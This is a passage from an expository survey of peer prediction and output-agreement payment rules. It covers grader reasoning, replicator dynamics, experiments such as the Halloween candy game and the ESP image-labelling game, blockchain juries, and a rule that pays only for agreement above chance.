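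*Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors* (Hellman, 2011) extends the result to some infinite sets of states. If signals follow a bell curve with average 0 and correlation ρ, a grader who sees x expects her peer to have seen ρx, so each step of reasoning multiplies the reported number by ρ. With ρ = 1/2, a grader with an impression of 2 would report 2, then 1, then 0.5, and after five steps about 0.06. Reasoning therefore removes the private information here too, but reports converge to the average impression, whereas the cutoff under match pay moves to an extreme.

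Any constant is an equilibrium under squared-distance pay, so equilibrium alone doesn't explain why players would choose the prior mean. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (Golub and Morris, 2020) studies people who care mainly about matching others but also a little about being right. This small concern for accuracy leaves only one equilibrium. As the concern shrinks towards zero, everyone's action approaches the prior expectation, whatever signals people receive and whomever they want to match. If Ruth and Omar put 10% of the weight on the true quality, Ruth reports about 0.51 for an essay she knows is worth 0 and 0.66 for one she knows is worth 1. With a weight of 1%, she reports 0.59 and 0.61.

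Golub and Morris also consider people who start from different priors but agree on how to interpret signals. If one person's signals are sufficiently less precise than everyone else's, the group ends up close to that person's prior expectation, even if all the others have very precise signals. They call this the "tyranny of the least-informed".

### Thinking, playing and talking

Player inference takes place in one person's head before she answers. Waggoner and Chen distinguish it from best-response dynamics and fictitious play, in which people play repeatedly and respond to what others have done. They don't claim that people do or should play this way.

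Ruth can reason her way to a constant report without any experience, but she needs to know how often strong essays are messy and what Omar can see. To learn it from results, she only needs to notice that Omar gives an L to 58% of the essays she considers strong. When graders learn from results, the designer sees Hs gradually become rarer, but graders who reason can report L from the first essay, leaving the designer no honest period to compare with.

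With squared-distance pay, reasoning and repeated play can also lead to different reports. Reasoning that begins with honest reports arrives at the prior mean. In repeated play, the graders' reports also move together, but nothing fixes their common level. If a fashion for generous marking raises everyone's reports by 0.1, no grader gains by returning to the old level.

Experiments on related games offer some evidence of how far real people reason in this way. *Level-k reasoning in a generalized beauty contest* (Shapiro, Shi and Zillante, 2014) tested models in which people reason a limited number of steps about others. The models predicted behaviour well when people had the same information and strong reasons to coordinate, and much less well otherwise. OA gives players strong reasons to coordinate, but they have different information. In *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public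 information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2025), people chose numbers that had to be close both to an unknown true value and to other people's choices. They put more weight on a public signal than on a private one. This is the direction the theory predicts, but leaning towards public information is a much weaker effect than ignoring private information altogether.

Conversation can have the opposite effect to silent reasoning. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) restates a theorem by Nielsen that people who keep exchanging estimates of some quantity will converge if each eventually learns everything relevant that the other knew. Suppose Ruth and Omar are reading a strong but messy essay and state their estimates honestly. Ruth says 1 and Omar says 0.467. Omar now knows that the essay is strong and changes his estimate to 1. Silent reasoning would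 have taken both of them to 0.60. OA keeps players apart to prevent collusion, but this also stops them from pooling what they know.

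## What happens in a population that copies the better-paid strategy?

A grader who cannot work out what the others see can still notice that a colleague earns more and copy that colleague's grading. Shnayder and colleagues model a large population that learns this way under output agreement (OA) and several other payment rules.

### The replicator equation

Each member of the population has a fixed strategy, such as "report what you saw" or "always enter 1". The mechanism keeps drawing small groups at random, gives each group a task and pays for matches. Let x_k be the share of people who use strategy k, U(k, x) their expected pay against the current population, and A(x) the average pay of everyone. Then

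dx_k/dt = x_k (U(k, x) − A(x)).

A strategy spreads if it pays more than the average and shrinks if it pays less. Biologists first used this equation, the *replicator dynamic*, to study evolution. Because x_k multiplies the whole right-hand side, a strategy that few people use spreads slowly at first, and one that nobody uses never appears.

Copying produces the same equation, as Fontanari (2024) shows in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*. A randomly chosen player compares her latest pay with another player's. If the other player earned more, she adopts that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Under OA, pay is either 1 or 0, so a grader who failed to match copies a colleague who did. Suppose honest graders match with probability p and constant graders with probability q. A constant grader who looks at an honest one becomes honest with probability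 p(1 − q), and an honest grader who looks at a constant one becomes constant with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, which is the gap in average pay, although no grader has computed an average. One unit of time is the period in which each grader makes one comparison on average.

The rule assumes that a grader can see her colleague's strategy. If she sees only that he entered a 1 and matched, she can't tell whether he read the essay. Shnayder and colleagues mention another interpretation that avoids this problem, in which the equation is the limit of a standard learning algorithm called *multiplicative weights*. An individual using this algorithm gradually favours the strategies that would have paid her best so far.

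### How large an honest majority has to be

In the first worked example, two honest graders match 75% of the time, and an honest grader matches someone who always enters 0 or always enters 1 in 45% and 55% of cases. Suppose a share h of the population is honest and everyone else always enters 0. The two groups earn

honest: 0.75h + 0.45(1 − h) = 0.45 + 0.30h,

always 0: 0.45h + 1·(1 − h) = 1 − 0.55h.

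Honesty pays more only if 0.85h exceeds 0.55, meaning h is above 11/17, or about 65%. If everyone else instead always enters 1, the honest earn 0.55 + 0.20h and the others earn 1 − 0.45h, so honesty pays more only if h is above 9/13, or about 69%. Both thresholds are calculations from Shnayder and colleagues' example and do not appear in their paper.

The same calculation works for any information structure. If honest graders match each other with probability m, and a constant report matches an honest grader with probability p, honesty grows when

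h > (1 − p) / (1 + m − 2p).

The right-hand side is above 1/2 whenever m is below 1. So unless honest graders always agree, honest reporting beats a single constant report only when more than a bare majority of graders are honest, however accurate they are.

Effort raises the thresholds further. If the effort of reading an essay offsets a tenth of the reward, honest graders must make up about 76% of the population to do better than graders who always report 0, and about 85% to do better than graders who always report 1. A higher reward makes the effort matter less, but it cannot bring the thresholds below 65% and 69%.

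In the generous-grader example, where even weak essays usually make a good impression, honesty pays less than "always 1" however large the honest majority is. The difference is 0.17h − 0.25, where h is the honest share of the population, and it is negative for every h from 0 to 1. If even a few people always enter 1, the rest gradually copy them.

### Why a divided opposition helps

All three strategies are usually present, and the outcome then depends on how many graders follow each of the two dishonest ones. Shnayder and colleagues plot runs that start with at least half the population honest and show that play can still end with everyone entering 0 or everyone entering 1. The next table follows one such run, calculated from the equation for the first worked example.

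| Time | Honest | Always 0 | Always 1 | Average match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 35% | 59% |
| 5 | 53% | 3% | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 39% | under 1% | 61% | 74% |
| 15 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 89% |
| 20 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 98% |

At the start, honest grading pays best, earning 0.635 against 0.625 for "always 1" and 0.375 for "always 0". But the graders who always enter 0 soon switch strategies. Honest graders matched them 45% of the time and "always 1" graders never did, so their disappearance lowers the honest graders' pay more. Within about one unit of time, "always 1" pays best. The honest share of the population peaks at 54% and then collapses.

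If the dishonest half instead splits evenly, with 25% of the population giving each constant report, honesty takes over the whole population. The two constant groups earn nothing from each other, while honest graders earn something from both. When half the population starts out honest, honesty survives only if graders who always enter 0 make up between about 21% and 35% of the population.

An equilibrium's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting mixtures that lead to it, and Shnayder and colleagues use the size of honesty's basin to measure how robust honesty is. They show the basin for this example as a shaded area but don't state its size. Solving the equation numerically shows that it covers about a fifth of all possible mixtures. The rest lead to a constant report, slightly more often "always 1" than "always 0".

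The average match rate rises throughout the table. As in player inference, it can never fall, because both members of a pair receive the same pay.

### Reports that lose only part of the information

With three or more possible signals, graders have options besides honesty and a constant report. Shnayder and colleagues let them merge two neighbouring grades, or always report one grade too high or one too low. They call merging an intermediate step between honesty and constant reports because it gives up some information in return for more matches.

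They test two example worlds in which 30% of essays are weak, 30% are medium and 40% are strong. In the first, a grader recognises each type 80% of the time and otherwise picks either of the other two with equal probability. In the second, she still recognises strong essays 80% of the time, but she recognises weak and medium essays only half the time and mistakes each for the other 40% of the time.

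The following match rates, calculated from the two worlds, show how well graders do under OA when they enter "weak" for both weak and medium impressions.

| | Errors spread evenly | Weak and medium hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest graders match | 66.0% | 51.6% |
| An honest grader and a merging one match | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Two merging graders match | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Honest share needed for honesty to grow | 63% | 99% |

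In the second world honesty is still a strict equilibrium, but barely. If 2% of graders start merging weak and medium, the others copy them until nobody distinguishes the two grades. The merged reports still identify strong essays fairly well. The merged rule also resists "always weak" better than honesty resisted merging, since it earns more than "always weak" as long as more than 73% of graders follow it. How much of the scale survives therefore depends on how easily graders can tell neighbouring grades apart.

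### Models fitted to real peer grading

Shnayder and colleagues then used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions with at least 100 assessments each. Nine questions had two possible grades, 67 had three, 25 had four and 3 had five. For each question, they estimated how common each hidden quality level was and how often graders gave each grade at each level, choosing the values that made the observed grades most likely. They then simulated the population on each fitted model from 100 random starting mixtures of strategies and counted how many ended in honesty.

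Besides OA, they tested the peer prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser and several newer mechanisms, which compare reports across tasks or across the whole population. They show the 104 basin sizes for each mechanism as box plots but give no number for OA, and their written conclusions are qualitative.

| Mechanism | Two-grade examples | Fitted course models |
|---|---|---|
| OA | Honesty has a limited basin in the first example and none with generous graders | Unstable, with play tending towards uninformative reports |
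| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which scores how well a report predicts a peer's | With generous graders, constant reports attract much more strongly than honesty | Unstable, like OA |
| Agreement above chance, with a reward only for identical grades | Honesty wins from the whole space | Basins of very different sizes, because neighbouring grades often go together |
| Correlated Agreement, which also rewards grades that tend to go together | Same as the row above | Among the most robust |
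| Logarithmic peer truth serum, with unlimited peers per task | Honesty wins from the whole space | Among the most robust |
| The same serum with three peers per task | Much smaller basins | Less robust |

The serum rewards a report that is more common among the peers on the task than in the population. In these courses a few students grade each submission, so the version with three peers is the realistic one. The simulations were slow, so Shnayder and colleagues gave the graders in that version only five strategies to choose from, and even its disappointing result therefore overstates how well it works.

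They also studied an older design by Jurca and Faltings that rewards near-agreement among several peers, so that a unanimous constant report earns nothing. They left it out of the course study because it handles only two grades. In the two-grade examples, it removed the equilibria in which everyone enters the same grade, but play still settled at mixtures very close to them. An equilibrium analysis restricted to pure strategies would have missed these mixtures.

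In the second three-grade world, merging weak and medium pays exactly as much as honesty under Correlated Agreement, so the mechanism needs an extra assumption to favor honesty. Shnayder and colleagues assume that people prefer honesty when the pay is equal, and subtract a tiny amount from the payoff of every other strategy that requires reading the essay. They argue that honesty takes no strategic thought. The assumption is plausible, but it decides the outcome in that world.

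### How far to trust the course results

The models describe what graders reported, since nobody could observe what they thought of the essays. Shnayder and colleagues treat the fitted models as representing genuine signals, and expect their conclusions to hold as long as reports stay close to what graders would have seen with full effort. But these courses did not score graders, so some grades were careless.

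Careless grades could make OA look worse than it is. In the first worked example, if 20% of grades were 1s entered without reading, a model fitted to the grades would put the honest share needed to beat "always 1" at 87% instead of 69%. If more than about 31% of grades were unread 1s, honesty would not be an equilibrium in the model, although it would be one for graders who read every essay. Shared superficial habits would make OA look better than it is, because honest reports would seem to agree more than they would otherwise.

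Random starting mixtures are also a demanding test because few of them are mostly honest. With three strategies, a random mixture is more than half honest one time in four. The questions with three grades had eight strategies, so the average starting mixture was only one eighth honest, and fewer than 1% were more than half honest. The results show how easily honesty takes over a population with no particular habits. A designer who has just asked everyone to be honest cares more about how many deviators an honest population can absorb, and OA does better on that measure. In the first worked example, an honest population can absorb up to 31% who always enter 1.

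Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that real peer assessments probably violate strong diagonalization, the condition that makes honesty a strict equilibrium under OA, especially when there are many grades. They draw on Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, who simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX. Students disagreed so often that effort gained them relatively little under every mechanism. The replicator dynamic spreads strategies in proportion to pay gaps, so these small gains also mean that an honest population recovers only slowly from careless grading.

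Students also have little time to switch strategies. Burrell and Schoenebeck estimate that a typical course has about ten assignments, with three to six submissions for each student to grade. If students compared results once per assignment, the run in the earlier table would stop at time 10, when 39% were still honest. The equation also describes an infinitely large population and ignores luck, as Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge. In a real course, a student with five graded essays may well copy a classmate who was just lucky.

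The favourable result for Correlated Agreement doesn't depend on a large population. Feng and colleagues consider just two people with two possible signals. Each person chooses between reporting honestly, swapping the two labels, always reporting the first label and always reporting the second, according to what each strategy has earned so far. They prove that under this mechanism the pair ends up either both honest or both swapping labels, as long as their learning rule concentrates quickly enough on a strategy that is ahead. They added this condition in 2026 to repair their 2022 proof. Shnayder and colleagues' population can't end up swapping labels, because their model doesn't include that strategy.

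### Why the threshold model is harsher on honesty

Under OA, an honest population can recover from quite large disturbances in the first worked example. In the threshold model with signals on a bell curve, a population at the only informative equilibrium does not return to it after even a small disturbance. Frongillo and colleagues attribute the contrast to two assumptions made by Shnayder and colleagues, that people have exactly as many signals as reports and that they can choose only from a fixed list of strategies. Either assumption alone is enough to let an honest population recover from some disturbances.

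If signals are as coarse as reports, no grader is on the borderline. Adding strategies then changes nothing important, because the only other pure strategy is to swap the labels.

A fixed list of strategies can protect the announced rule even when signals are fine-grained. In the bell-curve example with a correlation of 1/2 and an announced cutoff of 0.1, graders might be limited to following the rule, always reporting L or always reporting H. Two graders who follow the rule match 66.8% of the time, so by the formula above the rule spreads if more than 77% follow it and the rest always report L, or if more than 73% follow it and the rest always report H. If a cutoff of 0.2 is added to the list, it displaces the announced rule completely, because it pays slightly more than 0.1 whichever of the two cutoffs the others use. If 0.4 is also on the list, it displaces 0.2.

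Copying takes far longer than the best-response dynamic to produce this drift. Graders who use the cutoff of 0.2 initially earn only about 0.0005 more per essay, and in the replicator equation that difference is the growth rate of their share. That share would take about 7,000 units of time to grow from 1% to half the population. In the best-response dynamic, which ignores the size of the gain, the error doubles in 0.7 units.

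Pay gaps between strategies are much larger when the cutoff is well away from 0. When others use a cutoff of 0.74, doubling it earns one more match in about 50 essays, and a small group that did so would double in size in about 35 units of time. People who only copy strategies that visibly pay more would therefore probably ignore small errors in the announced cutoff, but a large error or a sizeable group of constant reporters could still change their behavior.

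## Do real people paid for agreement stop reporting what they see?

In the experiment that tests this most directly, many people paid for agreement stopped reporting what they saw. After about five minutes of play, more than a third of the groups paid for plain agreement had settled on giving one answer whatever they saw, and fewer than one in 25 had settled on reporting honestly. In other studies, people paid to agree stayed close to the truth or drifted only to vague but correct answers.

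### A game about Halloween candy

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran their experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 3,533 people over 65 days. Of these, 1,988 played in the main experiment, and the rest took part in a pilot or dropped out before playing.

The players acted as children visiting a house on Halloween. The house is equally likely to be type A, which gives out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, or type B, which gives out 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays them according to their claims. The candy is the signal, the claim is the report, and nobody checks the type of house. A child with M&M's should expect another child to have M&M's with probability 0.59, and a child with gummy bears should expect another to have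 gummy bears with probability 0.66. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium under output agreement (OA).

Before playing, people worked through an 11-page tutorial and had to pass a quiz. The instructions stressed that a player could claim either candy and that the clown could not check. Gao and colleagues included this because workers on the site tend to expect punishment for misreporting. These instructions make the game a cleaner test of the theory, but they also remove much of people's usual reluctance to lie, so people might be more honest in a real grading scheme.

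Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims in earlier rounds. Each received $1.00 plus a bonus of her average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

In the version I call plain agreement, a player earned 1.50 if her claim matched a randomly chosen partner's and 0.10 if it did not.

This is the basic 1-or-0 rule on a different scale. A tilted version paid 1.50 for matching on M&M's and 1.20 for matching on gummy bears. When players didn't match, it paid 0.10 to a player who had claimed M&M's and 0.30 to one who had claimed gummy bears. Honest groups would earn an average of 0.98 per round under plain agreement and 0.91 under the tilted version, while groups that always claimed M&M's would earn 1.50 under both.

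A single claim doesn't reveal a player's strategy, since someone who receives gummy bears and says so may be honest or may claim gummy bears every time. Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that a player follows one of a few unobserved strategies in each round and may switch between rounds with fixed probabilities. A strategy consists of two probabilities, the chance of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and the chance of claiming them after receiving gummy bears. The researchers searched for the strategies and switching probabilities that make the observed claims most likely.

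The model found four strategies for each version of the game without any being specified in advance, and most were close to honesty or to a constant claim. Under plain agreement, for example, players using the "honest" strategy claimed M&M's 96% of the time after seeing M&M's and 1% of the time after seeing gummy bears. The model unrealistically assumes that players switch strategies at random rather than in response to their partners, but a simpler check that compared each player's claims directly with the equilibrium strategies gave almost the same results.

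### What the groups settled on

| Version | Groups | Pay if all claim the same | Pay if all are honest | Average pay earned | Groups ending uniform | Groups ending honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted agreement | 103 of three | 1.50 or 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.13 | about 46%, on M&M's | about 5% |
| Plain agreement | 104 of three | 1.50 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| No uniform equilibrium | 103 of four | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | not an equilibrium | none |
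| Uniform claims pay little | 103 of four | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.57 | under 2%, on M&M's | none |

Under tilted agreement, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third started to during the game. The share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. About 15% of players were honest in every round, but they were rarely in a group with two others who did the same.

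Gao and colleagues hoped that plain agreement would make coordination harder, because neither candy paid more than the other. It did at first, and 32% of players began honestly, twice the share under tilted agreement. But 55% of all candies were gummy bears, which was enough to give players an answer to coordinate on. Nearly all the players who began honestly and then switched went to "always gummy bears", and some said in the exit survey that they had noticed others were more likely to have that candy.

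The theory predicts a shift in this direction, and a calculation shows why groups of three make it so easily. Suppose one of a player's two partners is honest and the other always claims gummy bears. If she receives M&M's, she matches 71% of the time by claiming gummy bears and 29% of the time by telling the truth. One player who ignores her candy can therefore lead the other two to ignore theirs. If 32% of players begin honestly, only about 3% of randomly formed groups begin with three honest members, which is close to the share that ended that way. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how groups with mixed habits coordinate than of how an honest group stops being honest.

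### Taking the uniform answers away

Jurca and Faltings proved in 2009 that if a player's pay depends on only one partner's claim, there is always some claim that would pay players more than honesty if they all made it regardless of what they saw. They also proposed a rule for four or more players that avoids this problem. In a simple version from Shnayder and colleagues, four players each report 0 or 1. A player earns a reward if exactly two of the other three made the same report as she did, nothing if all three did, and a small amount if none did, so each player wants to be in a majority that isn't unanimous. The designer has to know the information structure to set the rewards so that honesty is still an equilibrium.

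Gao and colleagues tested two rules of this kind. The table shows what a player earned for each claim.

| Others (of three) who claim M&M's | No uniform equilibrium: M&M's | No uniform equilibrium: gummy bears | Uniform claims pay little: M&M's | Uniform claims pay little: gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
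| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Under the rule with no uniform equilibrium, a player in a unanimous group gains 0.10 by reporting differently. Uninformative equilibria remain, because three players can always claim one candy while the fourth always claims the other. The three then earn 1.50 each and the fourth earns 0.90. Under the other rule, unanimity is an equilibrium but pays only 0.15. No payment rule of this type for four players can remove both the unanimous and the three-to-one equilibria.

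Both rules kept groups from settling on a uniform claim, but none of the 206 groups settled on honesty. Under the rule with no uniform equilibrium, 20% of players were honest throughout, and fewer than 5% of groups reached the three-against-one arrangement. More than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, claiming M&M's 54% of the time after seeing M&M's and 42% of the time after seeing gummy bears. The payment table may have confused them. Even a player who understood it had little reason to prefer either claim, because she would earn about 0.81 with either one if her partners claimed at random.

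The rule under which uniform claims pay little was a weaker test of honesty than it appears. If everyone else is honest, its payment table gives a player with gummy bears about 0.39 for reporting them and 0.37 for claiming M&M's. If one of the other three players always claims M&M's, she earns more by claiming them too. By the end, 26% of players always claimed M&M's. Players earned more on average than honest groups would have, so their behaviour is hard to call a mistake.

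### Honesty at a flat rate

Gao and colleagues also had 411 people play alone for 0.90 per round, whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them reported their candy honestly in all 20 rounds. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty is the easiest choice when pay is constant, while pay for agreement prompts people to look for a choice that pays more.

Players on flat pay had no partners and saw nobody else's claims, so the difference could come from the payment rule, from watching others, or from both. Reading a candy also takes no effort, whereas a grader on a flat fee might not open the essay. Preventing that is the main reason to pay for agreement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that peer prediction may do better where honesty takes much more effort than strategic play. But it could also do worse there, since giving a uniform answer takes less work.

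### Counting cameras in a crowd

The best evidence on a laborious task comes from *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014). The researchers asked workers on the same marketplace to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The correct answer was 34. Some workers first read that earlier images had contained 60 such devices on average, others read that the average was 34, and the rest received no hint.

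All the payment schemes were designed to pay about five cents per worker. The scheme corresponding to OA paid one cent, plus four more if the count came within 1 of another worker's. A variant called the Peer Truth Serum paid one cent extra for a match near the current average count and six cents extra for a match anywhere else, so a worker who repeated the hint could earn little. The table shows how far the average answer in each condition was from 34.

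| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat five cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Flat one cent | 0.15 | 2.84 | 4.26 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for agreement | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

Workers paid for agreement still used the photograph. Their average answer was off by about 3, and it would have been off by 26 if everyone had answered 60. But agreement pay did not eliminate the bias. Its improvement over flat pay with the misleading hint was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), whereas the improvement under the Peer Truth Serum was (p = 0.009). Agreement pay's advantage over flat pay also disappears in two of the three columns when the comparison is with one cent, the amount workers were sure to get under the agreement scheme.

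These figures are errors of the group average, which can be close to 34 even when many workers are careless, because low and high guesses cancel out. They do rule out a wholesale move to a wrong answer. The Bayesian truth serum, which also asks workers to predict others' answers, probably did poorly because workers were confused, since 28.5% found that version difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes.

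Faltings and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that support paying for agreement. Huang and Fu (2013) asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words and paid a bonus for matching one randomly chosen peer. This bonus raised accuracy more than a bonus for matching a verified answer. Shaw, Horton and Chen tested many incentives for classifying website content and found agreement-based schemes the most effective. Faltings and colleagues point out that no answer in these tasks was much more likely than the others beforehand, so workers had no obvious common answer. Honesty should be an equilibrium of output agreement under these conditions.

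### Why the experiments disagree

Shnayder and colleagues suggest that workers found it harder to coordinate on the counting task because it had many possible answers. This is plausible, since two strangers choosing between two candies will agree half the time by luck but will almost never agree if each picks a number.

However, the hint of 60 gave every worker the same number to pick, and they didn't pick it, even though they had more to gain from a common answer than the candy players did. If honest counts had a standard deviation of 5, two of them would fall within 1 of each other only about one time in six, whereas workers who all wrote 60 would always match. The number of possible answers probably matters less than whether one of them stands out and whether people can learn that others are using it.

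The candy players had that chance, because they saw their partners' claims after every round and stayed with the same partners for the whole game. The camera counters answered once and never learned what anyone else had written. Faltings and colleagues similarly object that the candy experiment's repeated game is far from normal for this kind of work. Gao and colleagues themselves note that fixed groups can sustain equilibria that a single round would not, and propose reshuffling the players after every round. No experiment described here varies only the number of answers, or only the feedback, so the explanation remains a guess.

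Evidence on plain OA over long periods is even thinner. The controlled evidence consists of 312 people who played 20 rounds each. With only two candies and two claims, players always knew which claim matched their candy, so the experiment could not show a cutoff gradually rising as it does in the threshold model. The theory of drifting cutoffs has not yet been tested with human graders.

### Generic words in the ESP game

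The ESP game ran for years with very large numbers of players but no control group. Google hosted a version, the Google Image Labeler, from 2006 to 2011. Robertson and colleagues examined labels for about 14,500 images and found the same pattern. Of the 496 images labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man", and of the 85 labelled "clouds", 68% were also labelled "sky". More than a tenth of the words players had already agreed on were colours. Players preferred "building" to "terraced house", and someone who recognised an oak had little reason to type "oak" when "tree" or "green" was more likely to match.

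These labels are coarser, but none is wrong, and they clearly depend on the picture. The program described earlier, which played without seeing the images, matched its partner on 81% of images that already had labels. The published totals imply that it matched on only about a tenth of the images that had none. If players had been typing the same few words whatever the picture showed, the program would have done well on those too.

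Players also knew more specific words than the ones they got credit for. Robertson and colleagues measured how surprising each word was, in bits, given the labels already attached. A word with a probability of 1 in 256 under their model counts as 8 bits. The first word a player typed averaged 8.7 bits, and the fifth and later words averaged 11.7. The more specific words came late, but a round ended at the first match, and the program usually matched on the second or third word its partner typed.

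Some of this would happen without any incentive, because obvious words come to mind first. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) shows that a strategic player would also choose common words. A wider vocabulary doesn't help a player who wants to match early, because replacing any rare word in her list with a common one makes an early match more likely, even if her partner uses rare words. The only exception is a picture for which all words are equally common.

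Either strategy or habit could therefore explain the labels, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The labels also come from a single period, so they don't show whether players chose more generic ones as they gained experience.

### What banning used words does

Von Ahn and Dabbish expected pairs to agree on general words first, so they designed taboo words, which are words that earlier pairs have agreed on and later pairs can't use. The ban also covers their singulars and plurals and any phrase that contains them. In the first version of the game, a word became taboo as soon as one pair had agreed on it. Once "man" is taboo, players have to agree on something else, and the image accumulates labels. According to *Games with a Purpose* (von Ahn, 2006), a match is also worth more points when the image has more taboo words. When pairs keep passing on an image because they can no longer agree,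 the game retires it for some months.

Taboo words also make collusion harder. Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested that a pair's answer to one image could become taboo for the rest of their session, so players who had agreed to type "a" every time could do so only once. Players might instead agree on a list, typing "one" for the first image and "two" for the second. But the game could require several pairs to agree on a word before accepting it as a label. A false label would then get through only if the same image came up in the same position for several colluding pairs.

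Banning the most popular answer leaves the incentive to agree in place, so players move to the next most popular one. In the Google data, later labels were easier to predict, falling from 9.2 bits for an image's first label to 7.5 for its fifth. The banned words seem to be part of the reason, because both partners can see them and each knows that the other can.

Bodoff and Vaknin (2013), in *Don’t Look Here*, tested the effect of displaying taboo words with 40 volunteers and 15 images. Half of the volunteers could see the taboo words, and the other half learned that a word was taboo only if they typed it. Those who could see them suggested words closer in meaning to the taboo words, with an average similarity of 0.21 against 0.18 on a scale based on a dictionary of word relations. The labels that pairs agreed on were also more alike, at 0.24 against 0.17.

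The effect is small, and the test for the first difference overstates the certainty because it treats 572 combinations of player and image as independent, although they come from only 40 people. Bodoff and Vaknin mention two possible causes: seeing "dog" may simply bring "animal" to mind, or players may use the banned word to coordinate because they expect their partner to do the same. The result is the same for the designer either way, and hiding the list of banned words is an easy partial remedy.

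Robertson and colleagues proposed stronger measures. The game could award points in proportion to how surprising a word is, or it could accept "frigate bird" at once but "black" only after ten seconds. Google awarded between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a word was, but this barely changed which words were best to type. In 95% of cases, a program that maximised points chose the same first word as one that maximised matches.

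Jain and Parkes work out how large the differences in points would have to be. If players care about matching on rare words and not about speed, typing the rarest word first becomes an equilibrium. Thinking harder is also an equilibrium if word frequencies follow the pattern typical of English and each step to a rarer word adds a fixed number of points. The designer would need to know which words suit each picture, but that is the information the game is meant to collect, so Jain and Parkes suggest adjusting the points afterwards as more labels come in.

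### Juries paid for voting with the majority

Some blockchain services settle disputes with a payment rule close to OA. Kleros, whose jurors hold its digital token, bases its design on SchellingCoin, a scheme in which people vote in secret on a yes-or-no question. Those in the majority gain 10% of their coins, and the others lose 10%. Kleros argues that each juror will vote for the truth because she expects others to. UMA is a similar system in which holders of another token vote. According to an article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026), both systems share the premise that a participant who wants the largest reward should ask what most other voters are likely to decide. UMA's position is that the "correct vote is determined by majority consensus".

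In Kleros' pilot Doges on Trial, jurors voted on whether entries belonged on a list of "doge" pictures, and most decisions were unanimous. According to Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3*, a juror who always voted the same way would have lost money, whichever answer she chose. Decisions therefore went both ways, and jurors were not all giving one constant vote. Unlike in OA, a juror who votes with a unanimous panel gains nothing, so jurors who all give one constant vote earn no more than jurors who agree honestly, although a juror who breaks away from either group still loses.

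The pilot was an easy test, because most people can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a particular dog. Even so, Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* examines several attempts to bribe jurors. Kleros tries to make bribery expensive by drawing small panels at random and enlarging them on appeal. A dispute in which jurors have to read evidence and could reasonably disagree would be a harder test of the rule. Kleros' *Uncommon answers* discusses how to penalise "lazy strategies" without penalising jurors who reach good rulings by unusual means, such as having an AI read the case.

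## What changes when only agreement above chance is paid?

Two graders who always enter 1 earn more under output agreement (OA) than two who read the essays, because OA pays for every match, including those they would also get by grading different essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a rule that subtracts the matches expected by chance. They designed it for tasks such as peer grading and image labelling, where people judge better if they try harder and the payer can observe neither their effort nor the right answer. In the threshold model, their rule reverses the drift, so a cutoff that has moved away from the middle returns to it, but the teacher still can't choose where the cutoff lies.

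### Subtracting the matches that chance would produce

Suppose Ruth and Omar both grade essay A, and Omar also grades an unrelated essay B. Ruth earns 1 if her grade for A matches Omar's grade for A, and loses 1 if it matches his grade for B.

If Ruth always enters 1, she gains nothing on average, because Omar is as likely to give a 1 to A as to B. If Omar also always enters 1, her gain and her penalty cancel on every essay. A constant report therefore earns zero on average whatever the other grader does. Two honest graders earn the difference between how often they match on the same essay and how often they match on different ones. In the first worked example, this is

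0.75 − (0.45² + 0.55²) = 0.75 − 0.505 = 0.245.

Paying only for agreement above chance also makes effort easier to reward. If Omar is honest, Ruth gains by reading the essay as long as she values the effort at less than 0.245 points. Paying ten times as much per point raises that limit to 2.45, and giving every essay the same report still earns nothing. Under output agreement, a larger reward also increases what graders can earn by all giving the same report regardless of the essay.

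The rule also fixes the problem in the generous-grader example, where even weak essays usually make a good impression. Signal 0 has a prior probability of 0.25, and OA led graders to hide it. The table shows a grader's expected pay if her peers are honest.

| Impression | OA, reports 0 | OA, reports 1 | Above chance, reports 0 | Above chance, reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
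| 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

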